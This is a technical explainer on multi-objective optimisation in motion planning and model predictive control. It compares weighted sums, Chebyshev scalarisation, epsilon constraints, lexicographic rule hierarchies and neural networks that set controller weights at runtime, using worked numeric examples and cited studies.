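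### A small change in weight can change the whole route

At w = 0.49, the weighted cost is 5.08 for A and 4.92 for C, so the robot takes C. At w = 0.51, the two weighted costs are swapped and the robot takes A. This change of 0.02 in w cuts the time cost from 9 to 1 and raises the risk cost from 1 to 9. Raising w further, from 0.51 to 1, does not change the robot's choice.

Small variations in a weight-setting model's outputs can change the plan. If its outputs for similar situations scatter around 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the scatter is roughly normal, the robot takes the risky route on about 16% of trips. Yet an output of 0.9 where 0.6 was intended would have no effect. If the outputs fluctuate while a car is approaching an obstacle, the car may alternate between plans to pass on the left and on the right. The average error in the weights is therefore a poor measure of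 such a model, and a designer learns more by comparing the resulting plans.

A customer who asks for equal attention to time and risk runs into a related problem. A model might reasonably answer with w = 0.5, but A and C then tie at 5, and the robot takes one of the two extremes. *gTLO* (Dornheim, 2022), a paper on multi-objective reinforcement learning, lists both effects among the practical drawbacks of linear weights: the learner can miss balanced solutions, and small changes in preference can cause huge changes in the policy.

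A customer who judges a route by its larger cost rates B at 6 and the other two at 9, which is 50% worse. Kalavadia and colleagues prove that, with n objectives, the largest weighted objective under the weighted-sum solution is at most n times the lowest achievable value, so with two objectives it is at most twice as large. Routes costing (0, 10) and (10, 0), with a third just above (5, 5), come close to that limit.

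### Evenly spaced weights, unevenly spaced outcomes

*A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997), the classic reference for these problems, explains the convexity limit geometrically. It also describes how evenly spaced weights can give very unevenly spaced outcomes, even when the front is convex.

If a continuous range of routes between A and C replaces B, and a route with time cost t has risk cost 9/t, the front is convex, so a weighted sum can reach every point on it. Minimising wt + (1 − w)·9/t gives t = 3√((1 − w)/w), as long as this value is between 1 and 9.

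| Weight on time | Time cost | Risk cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 4.58 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 4.58 | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 9.00 | 1.00 |

Three of the five routes have time costs between 1.9 and 4.6, and none falls between 4.6 and 9. To get time costs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the designer would need weights of 0.90, 0.50, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.10.

The weights determine the slope of the front at the chosen point. Where the front bends sharply, its slope changes a lot over a short distance, so many different weights lead to nearly the same outcome. A narrow range of weights covers a long stretch where the front is almost straight. If the front is a perfectly straight line from A to C, all the outcomes on it tie at a weight of 0.5, and the choice jumps from one end to the other as the weight passes that value, just as it does with three routes.

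*An Efficient Method for Multiobjective Optimal Control* (Kumar and Vladimirsky, 2018) also warns that evenly spaced weights often give very unevenly spaced points on the front. A designer who tests weights at equal intervals may see many similar behaviours and wrongly conclude that few others exist. The unevenness also affects weights set at runtime. In the continuous example, changing w from 0.50 to 0.52 changes the time cost by 0.12, while changing it from 0.10 to 0.12 changes the time cost by 0.88.

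### Averages over many trips

Reinforcement learning usually maximises an expected return, which is an average over many episodes, and a policy can choose actions at random. If the delivery robot tosses a fair coin between A and C before each trip, its average cost is (5, 5), which is better than B on both objectives. B is then no longer Pareto-optimal for an operator who cares only about averages, and the operator loses nothing if the planner never chooses it.

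*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows more generally that linear scalarisation finds every Pareto-optimal policy when policies may be random, but may miss some when they must be deterministic. Its counterexample is a single choice among several options, much like the three routes. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to decision problems with uncertain models, therefore addresses, for each class of policies, whether scalarisation can find every Pareto-optimal one.

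In practice, an operator cannot use the weight to choose a particular random mixture of A and C. The coin toss minimises the weighted sum only at w = 0.5, where it ties with A, C and every other mixture of the two. For example, a policy that takes A nine times out of ten has an average cost of (1.8, 8.2) and is optimal at the same weight. A learning algorithm that looks for a deterministic policy will return A or C.

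No single trip costs (5, 5), either. Half the trips cost (1, 9) and the other half (9, 1). Whether this matters depends on the order in which one averages and scores. Take the customer who judges a trip by the larger of its two costs:

- The scalarised expected return averages the trips first and then scores the average. The coin toss scores 5 and B scores 6, so the coin toss is better.
- The expected scalarised return scores each trip first and then averages the scores. Every trip under the coin toss scores 9, so its average is 9, and B is better with 6.

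With a weighted sum, it makes no difference whether averaging or weighting comes first. At equal weights, the coin toss scores 5 and B scores 6 either way. Dornheim shows that the two criteria agree for all linear weights, because a weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sums. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms add up rewards step by step, so they can use a weighted sum unmodified, which helps explain why linear scalarisation is so common. But the same linearity means that a weighted sum of these costs cannot express a preference for dependable trips over a gamble with a slightly better average.

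An operator with thousands of deliveries a day may reasonably care about averages, but a passenger going to the airport has only one trip. An ordinary MPC controller also doesn't randomise, since it computes the same plan whenever the state, weights and solver's starting guess are the same. The relevant front for a single drive under MPC is therefore the one without randomisation.

### Obstacles, discrete choices and nonlinear dynamics

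The averaging argument fails around obstacles. If one plan passes a parked van on the left and another passes it on the right, their average runs into the van. Wilde and colleagues show this with a robot that must pass two obstacles while keeping its path short and staying far from them. A weighted sum gave many paths between the obstacles but only a few around them, and no choice of weights produced an intermediate compromise. In an indoor example from Kalavadia and colleagues, the compromise that a weighted sum cannot reach is a path between the obstacles.

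Discrete choices have the same effect. A car can overtake a lorry or stay behind it, but stopping partway through the manoeuvre is not a useful compromise. Nonlinear dynamics can also make a front non-convex, even on an empty road. A car's sideways speed depends on its forward speed multiplied by the sine of its heading, so averaging two sequences of steering and throttle commands does not average the two paths. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026), which covers planning under a robot's dynamics, rejects the weighted sum for finding the full set of trade-offs because it reaches only points on the convex hull.

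Researchers in optimal control have published fronts with such gaps. Kaya and Maurer cite one from their earlier work on a fed-batch bioreactor, a tank that receives nutrients during the process. The weighted sum failed to produce the non-convex parts of that front.

Kumar and Vladimirsky found another non-convex front in a flight-planning problem that Ian Mitchell and Shankar Sastry had studied with weighted sums. An aircraft flies between two cities, and its two costs are fuel and the threat of storms. Its speed and fuel consumption are constant, so the fuel cost is the length of the path. The threat per unit of distance is 4 in parts of two rectangular bars, 12 in the rest of them, and 1 elsewhere. Mitchell and Sastry had acknowledged that their method could miss a feasible path on a non-convex front, but they reported that non-convexity had not been a problem in their experiments. Kumar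 and Vladimirsky computed the lowest threat for each possible fuel budget, which does not require a convex front, and found that parts of the front were non-convex. They repeated the calculation with fuel and threat exchanged, and the two computed fronts grew more alike as they refined the grid.

Gaps like these matter most when one of the costs has a limit. Suppose the delivery robot's time cost may not exceed 7. The best route within the limit is B, with a risk cost of 6. An engineer who tries every weight and then discards the routes that are too slow is left with A, whose risk cost is 9. Mitchell and Sastry suggested using the results for neighbouring weights to bound the error in a gap. Kumar and Vladimirsky consider this potentially very inaccurate because fronts in optimal control often have jumps.

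### A front estimated from driving data

These fronts come from models, but *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (Elayan and Kontar, 2026) estimates one from recordings of automated cars in Washington, D.C. Some of the cars turned left at four city intersections. Another 21, with a lower level of automation, drove along half a kilometre of motorway.

Elayan and Kontar scored every recorded moment from 0 to 1 on safety, efficiency and interaction, where higher is better. The safety score comes from an estimate of collision risk. The efficiency score combines the distance to the car in front with how much the car behind amplifies changes in acceleration. The interaction score combines jerk and deceleration. The front consists of the moments that are Pareto-optimal among all those recorded.

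Only 43 moments, or 0.23%, met this test. These moments averaged 0.92 for safety, 0.94 for efficiency and 0.76 for interaction, compared with 0.76, 0.80 and 0.50 for the rest. Elayan and Kontar conclude that the cars rarely did well on all three objectives at once, and that interaction had the most room for improvement.

The small percentage is weak evidence for the first conclusion. The figures imply about 18,700 recorded moments. If the three scores were independent random numbers, about 55 moments would be on the front by chance, slightly more than the 43 in the data. A small share on the front therefore doesn't show whether the driving is good or bad.

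This front also may not represent choices open to a controller, because each point is a single moment, whereas a controller trades off costs over a whole plan. A car with low jerk at one moment may brake hard at the next. The moments also come from different traffic situations, so a car at a crowded intersection may be unable to reach a score that another car achieved with more space around it. Elayan and Kontar acknowledge the small number of cars and the narrow range of manoeuvres.

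The recordings could still help show how much a weighted sum would miss. Elayan and Kontar compare a smooth surface fitted to the 43 points with their convex hull, and prefer the surface because the hull has sharp edges and is sensitive to noise. They do not report how many of the 43 points lie on the hull, a count that would show how many of the recorded compromises some choice of weights could select.

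### Changing the weights during a trip

Runtime weights can reach some outcomes that static weights cannot. Suppose the robot's trip has two legs, each with a busy road and a quiet path. Each leg has costs of (0.5, 4.5) by road and (4.5, 0.5) by path, and switching between them at the midpoint adds (1, 1). Taking the road throughout gives the costs of A, taking the path throughout gives those of C, and switching gives (6, 6), the costs of B.

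With w = 0.6 for the whole trip, the robot stays on the road. If w drops to 0.3 at the midpoint, staying on the road for the second leg has a weighted cost of 3.3 and switching to the path has a weighted cost of 2.7, so the robot switches. The trip then ends at (6, 6), which no static weight could achieve.

Kalavadia and colleagues use the same idea in their search for paths. A path can lie on a non-convex part of the front for the whole journey while one of its segments lies on a convex part of the front for that segment. A planner can then find that segment using a weighted sum with weights chosen for it. They found this to be common in their simulations, but it isn't guaranteed on an arbitrary graph. The method also requires choosing where to split the path and which weights to use on each segment. They describe this choice as NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case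 in a reasonable time.

Changing the weights at the wrong moments can make the result worse than any static choice. In a three-leg version of the same trip, each leg costs (0.33, 3) by road or (3, 0.33) by path, and each switch between them adds the same cost as before. If w goes from 0.9 to 0.1 and back to 0.9, the robot takes the road, then the path, then the road again, for a total cost of about (5.7, 8.3). Two legs by road followed by one by path would have cost about (4.7, 7.3), which is better on both objectives. Each plan was Pareto-optimal when the robot made it, but the completed trip was not. The sufficiency proof assumes fixed weights, so it does not cover this trip. When weights change at runtime, designers therefore have to compare the costs of completed trips.

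## What can replace the weighted sum?

A designer who wants the delivery robot to take route B can replace the weighted sum with a method that selects B directly, without changing the weights halfway through the trip. Such methods combine the costs in different ways. They differ in which outcomes they can reach, how much computation they need, and which numbers a designer or a learned model has to supply.

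### The largest weighted cost

The weighted maximum, also called Chebyshev scalarisation, judges a plan by its worst objective. The planner minimises

maxᵢ wᵢ (Fᵢ(x) − zᵢ),

where the ideal point z lists the lowest value that each objective can reach on its own. For the three routes z is (1, 1), because A has the lowest time cost and C the lowest risk cost. With both weights at 0.5, A scores 4, B scores 2.5 and C scores 4, so the robot takes B. It does so for any weight on time between about 0.38 and 0.62. If a learned model's outputs scatter a little around 0.5, the robot no longer jumps between the two extreme routes.

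On the graph of time against risk, outcomes with the same weighted maximum form a right-angled corner. This corner can reach into a dent in the front that the weighted sum's straight line cannot enter. Kaya and Maurer state that when the objectives are never negative, a plan is a weak Pareto minimum exactly when it minimises the weighted maximum for some positive weights. The theorem does not require convexity.

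The weights also mean something different here. To aim at a particular outcome F, the designer makes each weight proportional to 1/(Fᵢ − zᵢ). An objective with twice the weight of another should end up half as far from its ideal value, if the front has an outcome in that direction. A learned model would output these weights in the same format, but weights tuned for a weighted sum would generally produce different behaviour.

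The theorem covers only weak Pareto minima, which can matter in practice. Suppose a route E costs (6, 4), making it as slow as B but safer. At equal weights both score 2.5, because time is the larger term for E and equals risk for B, so the planner may return B. Kalavadia and colleagues describe the usual remedy, adding a small multiple ρ of the sum of all objectives. With ρ = 0.001, E scores 2.510 and B scores 2.512. A large ρ brings back the weighted sum's problem, since the added term is itself a weighted sum. With only the original three routes, B no longer has the lowest score once ρ exceeds 0.75.

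Finding the ideal point takes one extra optimisation per objective, and in MPC the point changes with the state. Errors in estimating it can also affect the robot's choice. For example, if the planner underestimates the lowest time cost by 5, the robot takes A at equal weights.

The maximum also has a kink wherever two weighted costs are equal, which is where balanced compromises such as B often lie. Solvers that follow gradients can have trouble there. Kaya and Maurer avoid the kink by introducing an extra variable α:

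minimise α, subject to wᵢ (Fᵢ(x) − zᵢ) ≤ α for every i.

This problem is smooth if the objectives and the other constraints are. In linear MPC, however, the squared costs move into the constraints, so a solver for ordinary quadratic programs is no longer enough. Kaya and Maurer also add an outer search that adjusts the weight to minimise a further "master" objective. This is again the tuning problem with a performance measure, except that the search can now reach the non-convex parts of the front.

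### Costs that no longer add up

Under a weighted sum, the best route through a junction always contains the best route to that junction. Standard route planners depend on this property, and the weighted maximum lacks it.

With a weighted maximum, the best way to continue a route depends on the costs so far. Suppose a robot can continue from a junction by road, at a cost of (0, 4), or by a quiet path, at a cost of (4, 0), and the weights are equal and costs are measured from zero. If the robot has already spent (1, 4), the path brings the total to (5, 4) and the road to (1, 8), so the path is better. If it has spent (4, 1), the road is better. An exact planner therefore has to keep every partial route that no other route dominates. Kalavadia and colleagues note that the weighted-maximum problem on a graph is NP-hard, whereas planners can solve the weighted-sum problem in polynomial time.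 In continuous planning, the maximum is not fundamentally harder than the sum.

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms have the same difficulty. They learn the expected sum of future rewards from each state, but under a weighted maximum the best action also depends on the costs accumulated so far, so the policy would need to observe those too. Smoothing the maximum makes it differentiable, but the best action still depends on past costs.

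Taking the maximum at every step and adding up the results restores additivity, but it can favour a worse trip. Suppose lower scores are better. A trip with two legs scoring (4, 0) and (0, 4) totals (4, 4), while a trip with two legs of (3, 3) totals (6, 6). Adding the maximums gives 8 for the first trip and 6 for the second, so the planner picks the second, which is worse on both objectives.

### A faster search for the weighted maximum

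Kalavadia and colleagues designed their planner, WM-LNS, to reduce the computation on graphs. It starts with a rough route and repeatedly rebuilds parts of it:

1. It removes a stretch of random length. Five rules compete to choose the stretch, for example the one with the highest weighted maximum or the one with the most unbalanced costs, and rules that have worked well get more turns.
2. It reconnects the two ends with an ordinary weighted-sum search, using new weights for that stretch.
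3. It scores the whole route by the weighted maximum under the user's original weights and remembers the best route found.
4. It sometimes continues from a worse route, to avoid getting stuck, and does so less often as the search goes on.

In a test with two objectives, path length and closeness to obstacles, each planner ran 2,000 times with random weights on a 500-point map. The weighted sum found 15 distinct Pareto-optimal paths, WM-LNS found 52, and an exact weighted-maximum search found 69. The weighted sum's paths dominated a 0.68 share of the objective space, compared with 0.77 for each of the other two methods. With risk as a third objective, the share rose only from 0.77 to 0.79, so the benefit depends heavily on the problem.

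| Simulated task | Exact search | WM-LNS | Average error of WM-LNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, two objectives, largest maps | 41.4 s | 9.1 s | 0.7% |
| Cluttered boxes, three objectives, largest maps | 84.5 s | 6.9 s | 2.7% |
| Robot arm in a kitchen, three objectives | 1,048.4 s | 2.7 s | 1.06% |

The error is the excess over the lowest possible weighted maximum. These times may be acceptable for choosing a route before departure, but they are far too long for a controller that replans many times a second.

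### Limits on all objectives but one

The epsilon-constraint method minimises one objective and puts a limit on each of the others:

minimise F₁(x), subject to Fⱼ(x) ≤ εⱼ for every j other than 1.

For example, minimising risk with a limit of 7 on time selects route B. Another example is minimising the storm threat for each fuel budget. The method can reach every Pareto-optimal outcome if the designer sets each limit to that outcome's own value. Any plan that met those limits with a lower F₁ would be at least as good on everything else, which contradicts Pareto optimality. Ties can again produce weakly optimal plans, and a small tie-breaking term again removes them.

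The method requires one optimisation for each choice of limits and involves no ideal point or kink. Kalavadia and colleagues group it with techniques for mapping the whole front, which in their view give a decision maker no way to target a preferred solution. That criticism seems too harsh when the decision maker can name a limit, such as arrival within 20 minutes.

A learned model would output the limits εⱼ. These have physical units, which makes them easier to check than weights, but they can leave the controller without a solution. If a car is already 0.5 metres off its path and the model sets a limit of 0.3 metres, no plan can satisfy the limit at the current step. Softening the limit solves this problem but adds a penalty weight that someone has to choose.

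A limit also implies an exchange rate. In the continuous range of routes with risk cost 9/t, a time limit of 2 gives a risk cost of 4.5, and a small increase in the limit lowers the risk cost at a rate of 2.25 per unit of time. A weighted sum with a weight of about 0.69 on time selects the same route. Solvers usually report this rate as the constraint's dual variable. In *A Multiobjective Optimization Perspective on the Stability of Economic MPC*, Zavala considers a controller that minimises operating cost under an adjustable stabilising constraint. He interprets that constraint's dual variable as a "price of stability", the rate at which economic performance worsens as the constraint is tightened.

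### Strict priority

Lexicographic ordering ranks the objectives and never trades a higher one for a lower one. The standard procedure solves one problem per objective, in order of priority:

minimise cᵢ(x), subject to cⱼ(x) = cⱼ* for every j < i,

where cⱼ* is the best value found for objective j in its turn. With time first the robot takes A, and with risk first it takes C. It never takes B, and with n objectives there are at most n! orders to try, so strict priority on raw costs can reach even fewer outcomes than a weighted sum.

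Lexicographic ordering is more useful when the costs measure rule violations, because many plans then tie at zero and the lower priorities decide among them. For example, if the first objective is the amount by which time exceeds 7, plans A and B both score zero, and B is chosen because its risk is lower.

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to cars that cannot obey every rule at once. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements over time, such as "always stay in the lane" or "eventually make progress". It also measures how strongly a trajectory violates each requirement.

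Ranking options strictly by rule priority causes two problems when violations are continuous. First, a difference of 0.001 in a high-priority rule overrides a huge difference in a lower one. Second, no single score can represent the ranking in general, because each value of the top objective would need its own interval of scores, separate from all the others. The top objective can take uncountably many values, but only countably many non-overlapping intervals fit on the number line.

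Halder and colleagues therefore round each violation to one of a few levels. In their example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. Collision has two levels, lack of progress has seven and leaving the lane has four, and the score is

s = 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane.

A trajectory that passes the obstacle and returns to its lane scores 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. One that stays in the lane but makes little progress scores 20, and one that collides scores 48. The two lower rules always add up to less than 32, so they cannot outweigh a collision. The score is still a weighted sum, but of rounded costs, with weights large enough to enforce the ranking.

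The full planner has 12 rules, from the vehicle's physical limits and collision avoidance down to comfort and keeping to a schedule. Two rules have two levels and the other ten have 32, so the largest weight is 2⁵¹, about 2 × 10¹⁵. Because the score changes in steps, it has no useful gradient for a solver to follow. The planner instead samples random input sequences, shifts its plan towards those with low scores, and narrows the sampling over 20 rounds.

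In 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios, the planner took 0.38 seconds on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for solving the objectives one after another. The sequential version found no feasible solution in 51.3% of scenarios. In the rest, the two methods' solutions were nearly equal in quality. The failure rate is weak evidence about sequential methods in general, because this version used the same sampling solver and enforced the earlier results by discarding samples. The faster planner was still too slow to replan at every 0.2-second time step on the computer used.

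Strict priority still requires some tuning. Halder and colleagues had to set the range of levels for each rule by hand, and they needed another weight to balance the size of a violation against its duration. A learned model could set the ranges of the levels or the order of the rules. But twelve rules have about 479 million possible orders, and swapping two rules can change the behaviour abruptly. It would therefore be safer to fix the top ranks and let the model adjust only the lower ones.

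Rulebooks are a more general form of rule hierarchy that can leave some rules unranked relative to each other. A designer can put collision avoidance above both lane keeping and the speed limit without ranking those two. The drawback, as Halder and colleagues point out, is that the rulebook may be unable to rank several of the remaining plans, so something else has to choose among them. One published design ranks groups of rules strictly and uses a weighted maximum within each group.

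### Tracking the ideal point

A controller can also aim for the outcome nearest to the ideal point. In its simplest form it minimises the distance

‖F(x) − z‖.

A and C are each a straight-line distance of 8 from (1, 1), and B is about 7.1 away, so choosing the closest route selects B. Adding the two differences instead gives 8, 10 and 8 for A, B and C, which is the same ranking as the equal-weight sum and rules B out. Straight-line distance can therefore select some outcomes that a weighted sum misses, but it would still miss a route deeper in the dent, at (7, 7), which is about 8.5 away.

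*Stability of multiobjective predictive control* (Zavala and Flores-Tlacuahuac, 2012) brought this approach to MPC under the name utopia tracking. The compromise is the Pareto-optimal steady-state outcome closest to the ideal point, and the controller keeps its vector of objectives as close to that compromise as possible. The controller doesn't need to compute a Pareto front while running, and the paper gives conditions under which it is stable. *Multi-objective Predictive Control for Non Steady-State Operation* (Maree and Imsland) replaces the steady-state target with one based on averages over time, for systems that do not settle.

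Grüne and Stieler classify utopia tracking as a no-preference method because nobody has to state weights. But the choice of units still implies a preference. If the engineer records time in units a tenth as large, A's distance from the ideal point stays at 8, while B's grows to about 50 and C's to 80, so the robot chooses A. A learned model would have to set the scale of each objective, or the target itself.

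### From a preference to a point on the front

Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp (2025), in *Individual Minima-Informed Multi-Objective Model Predictive Control for Fixed Point Stabilization*, deal with the scaling problem by measuring the range of each objective at every control step. The user supplies a preference vector β, whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1. One of their two new methods works as follows:

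1. Minimise each objective alone from the current state, and record all the costs of each resulting plan. These outcomes are the individual minima.
2. For each objective, take the worst value among these outcomes. Together, these values form the nadir point N.
3. Average the individual minima, using β as the weights, to get a point p.
4. Find the plan that gets furthest from N in the direction of p, and apply its first input.

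The last step solves

maximise l, subject to F(x) ≤ N + l (p − N).

For the three routes, the individual minima are (1, 9) and (9, 1), so N is (9, 9). An equal preference puts p at (5, 5). The largest possible l is then 0.75 for B and 0 for A and C, which each have a cost of 9. The robot therefore takes B, as it does for every other mixed preference. It takes A or C only when an entry of the preference is exactly 1.

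With n objectives, this takes n + 1 optimisations, or two rounds if the first n run in parallel. A learned model would output β without needing the current range of each objective.

Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp compared six methods on two artificial fronts with three objectives. Coverage is the share of the front that some preference can reach. The translation score measures how close each chosen outcome is to the point that the preference should select, based on distances along the front. The table shows three methods' scores on the regular and irregular fronts.

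| Method | Coverage, regular / irregular | Translation, regular / irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, scaled by the measured ranges | 100% / 100% | 94% / 64% |
| From the nadir point towards p | 100% / 100% | 94% / 91% |
| From p, at right angles to the plane through the rescaled minima | 61% / 91% | 86% / 94% |

The scaled weighted sum could reach the whole irregular front, but it mapped most preferences to the edges. The two new methods in the last rows translated preferences much better on that front. The weighted sum covered both fronts completely, so this comparison does not test non-convex fronts.

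The second test, a simulated room with controlled temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide, did have a non-convex front, but the individual minima were so extreme that the new methods also missed large parts of it. Across eight test cases, no method was clearly best, though one that picks the "knee" of the front was clearly worst. The evidence for better translation therefore comes from the artificial fronts.

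The controller also requires that no objective's predicted cost exceed its value at the previous step. With suitable terminal costs and a terminal region, Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp prove that the system converges to its target under all six methods. The same requirement limits how much a change in preference can affect the controller's behavior. If a learned model suddenly prioritizes comfort, the controller can give up speed only until the predicted speed cost reaches its previous value.

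### Same costs, different context

All of these methods compare plans by their costs. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) argues that costs alone may not be enough. The paper is about AI assistants, which must sometimes put privacy or safety above helpfulness, but its argument also applies to controllers.

Suppose a car can carry on, with costs of 1 for time and 0 for lane deviation, or pull aside, with costs of 4 for time and 3 for lane deviation. It should carry on if the road behind is empty and pull aside if an ambulance is approaching. The costs are the same in both situations, so any fixed weights rank the two actions the same way, and that ranking must be wrong in one of the situations. Zhou and colleagues prove this for weighted sums. Their proof relies only on the costs being identical, so it also rules out a fixed weighted maximum, fixed limits and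 a fixed priority order over the same costs.

One reply is to let the weights depend on the context. This works for some pairs of options. If the weight on time is higher for an urgent parcel than for a fragile one, the delivery robot can take A with the urgent parcel and C with the fragile one. Zhou and colleagues accept scalarisation as adequate once the system represents the variables that decide which constraints apply.

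Changing the weights doesn't help with the ambulance. Carrying on is better for both time and lane position, so no non-negative weights give pulling aside the lower total cost. The designer has to add something to the problem, such as a cost of 1 for obstructing an ambulance, which is zero when none is near. The costs then differ between the two situations, and a fixed weight above 6 on the new term is enough to make the car pull aside. Changing the weights also can't help if a context calls for a compromise like B.

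Even an objective with a large weight can be outweighed. If traffic raises the penalty for pulling aside from 7 to 10, a weight of 8 on obstructing an ambulance is no longer enough, and the car doesn't pull aside. A constraint that applies whenever an ambulance is near can't be outweighed this way. Halder and colleagues include such a constraint as the third rule in their order. It requires the car to move aside and slow down if an ambulance is close.

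Every version of the reply also depends on what the weight-setting model can observe. A network that receives only speed and road curvature will output the same weights whether or not an ambulance is behind the car, so the impossibility argument still applies to it. The designer has to decide which facts the network receives, and which of them should activate a constraint instead of changing a weight.

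## How does a neural network set a controller's weights while it runs?

In weights-varying MPC, a neural network computes the controller's weights during operation so that they can depend on the context. The network takes in recent measurements and a preview of the road and outputs a set of weights, which the MPC controller uses to plan. Zarrouki and colleagues introduced the approach under this name in 2021, and their 2026 version controls simulated full-size racing cars.

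Engineers changed MPC weights online before they used neural networks for it. In 2017, Barreiro-Gomez, Ocampo-Martinez and Quijano used a rule from evolutionary game theory to retune the controller of a water supply network (*Dynamical Tuning for MPC using Population Games*). At each step, an objective gains weight if its "fitness" is above the average of all objectives and loses weight if it is below. Fitness depends on where the system operates relative to a desired region of the Pareto front. The rule keeps the sum of the weights at 1 but does not by itself stop a small weight from falling below zero. Kostadinov and Scaramuzza alternated between planning a quadrotor's motion and raising the weights on quantities with large predicted errors. In simulation, this made tracking up to 70% more accurate than with fixed weights.

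*Enhancing situational awareness and performance*, a 2019 paper on adaptive cruise control, introduced reinforcement learning to this problem. It uses a trained agent to map the movements of surrounding vehicles to MPC weights. The 2021 network of Zarrouki and colleagues set weights from the car's current state and recent errors, without a preview of the road. Their 2024 version added a preview and chose from a catalogue of weight sets instead of computing new values.

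### One control step

The 2026 controller follows a racing line and speed profile that a separate planner supplies. It repeats this cycle 50 times a second:

1. The software collects the network's inputs: the last few values of speed and yaw rate (how fast the car is rotating), the last few errors in lateral position and speed, and the target speed and curvature at several points over the next 2.6 seconds.
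2. The network outputs seven numbers, which a fixed formula turns into seven positive weights. Five of them multiply the squared errors in lateral position, heading, speed, longitudinal acceleration and lateral acceleration. The other two multiply the squared jerk and the squared steering rate.
3. The controller puts these weights into its cost.
4. The solver searches for the best plan. The car model and the constraints stay as they were, including the limits on steering, jerk, engine power, braking and the combined acceleration the tyres can supply.
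5. The controller applies the plan's first jerk and steering rate, and the cycle starts again 0.02 seconds later.

At 80 m/s, the car travels 1.6 metres between weight updates, and the preview covers about 200 metres. The preview lets the network change the weights before the car reaches a bend. The error history helps the network distinguish a brief disturbance from a persistent error, such as one caused by a flaw in the car model. The network does not receive the car's position on the circuit, so it cannot simply store one set of weights for each corner.

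### Keeping the weights positive and bounded

A raw network output can be any number, including a negative one. A negative weight would reward the controller for making an error larger, and weights of very different sizes can cause numerical trouble in the solver. Zarrouki and colleagues therefore pass each output y through a scaled hyperbolic tangent:

w = (w_max − w_min)/2 · tanh(y) + (w_max + w_min)/2.

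Since tanh(y) lies between −1 and 1, w always lies between w_min and w_max. With bounds of 0.1 and 10, an output of 0 gives a weight of 5.05, an output of 1 gives 8.82 and an output of −1 gives 1.28. An output of 3 gives 9.98, and even an output of 1,000 gives no more than 10.

Training slows near the bounds. At y = 0, a small change in the output changes the weight by 4.95 times as much. At y = 3, the factor is only 0.05, so a network that has drifted to the edge of the range gets very weak corrections. Clipping the weight at the bound instead would remove the correction entirely.

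The formula also spaces the weights evenly, although their effect often depends on their order of magnitude. In the example, weights from 1 to 10 take up 91% of the range of tanh, and weights from 0.1 to 1 take up the other 9%. A designer who expects small weights to matter could apply the same formula to the logarithm of the weight, and an output of 0 would then give a weight of 1.

People set the bounds. Zarrouki and colleagues took them from earlier fixed-weight tuning of each car, so the network searches a region already identified through hand tuning.

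### Learning from what the car did

The network needs a training signal, and one source is the car's measured behaviour. Zarrouki and colleagues score every control step with the performance loss

L = a₁ (speed error)² + a₂ (lateral error)² + a₃ P(jerk) + a₄ P(steering rate).

P is the square of its argument up to a set limit and grows exponentially above it. As printed, the formula for P drops to zero just above the limit before rising again, which may be a misprint. The reward is −L, so returns are negative, and returns closer to zero are better.

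The training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method. During training, it draws random controller weights around those the network outputs and records what happens. A second network, the critic, predicts the return from the current situation. The difference between the actual result and this prediction is called the advantage.

Suppose the critic predicts a return of −40. The car then receives a reward of −0.3, and the critic predicts −39 from the new situation. If we ignore the discount on later rewards, these add up to −39.3, which is 0.7 better than the critic first predicted. PPO therefore makes the network more likely to choose the same controller weights in similar situations. It limits how much this probability can change in one round of updates, because a few lucky results could otherwise change the network too much.

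This signal reflects the real objective, including the effects of errors in the controller's model, but it is noisy. One simulated run of 135 seconds contains 6,750 choices of weights, and the result of a late braking manoeuvre may be due to any of the choices before it. PPO has to average over many runs to find out which choices helped.

### Differentiating through the solver

The other training signal comes from the solver. Differentiable MPC computes how the optimal plan would change if the weights changed slightly, without driving the car again. It does this by differentiating the optimality conditions that the plan has to satisfy, because there is no formula for the plan itself.

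The one-dimensional system shows how this works. Let the state be x = 1 and let the controller plan one step ahead, choosing u to minimise

(1 + u)² + r u².

At the optimum, half the derivative with respect to u is zero:

R(u, r) = (1 + u) + r u = 0.

If r changes slightly, u has to change so that R stays at zero. This requires

(∂R/∂u) du + (∂R/∂r) dr = 0, and so du/dr = −(∂R/∂r)/(∂R/∂u) = −u/(1 + r).

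With r = 1, the best input is −0.5 and du/dr is 0.25. Raising r to 1.1 should therefore increase the input by about 0.025, to −0.475, and the exact value is −0.476.

For a full MPC problem, z contains all the planned states and inputs, together with one multiplier for each constraint. R(z, w) = 0 stands for the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which are the optimality conditions for a constrained problem. The implicit function theorem then gives

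∂z/∂w = −(∂R/∂z)⁻¹ ∂R/∂w.

*Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU via Smoothed ADMM* (2026) states the main requirement, that the matrix ∂R/∂z be invertible. Multiplying ∂z/∂w by the gradient of the loss with respect to the plan shows how to change the weights to reduce the loss. Multiplying again by the derivative of the weights with respect to the network's parameters shows how to adjust the network.

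Constraints complicate the calculation. If the input in the example may not exceed 0.4 in size, the controller chooses −0.4 for every r up to 1.5. The derivative is zero below r = 1.5, even though r does affect the input above that value. At r = 1.5 the derivative jumps to 0.16. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, explains that the solution has no derivative at such points, where the set of active constraints changes. The standard remedy it describes is to smooth the optimality conditions as an interior-point solver does, by replacing the hard limit with a penalty that rises steeply near it. With a logarithmic penalty multiplied by 0.01, the input at r = 1 is −0.379 and the derivative is 0.028, which gives a weak signal about the effect of r.

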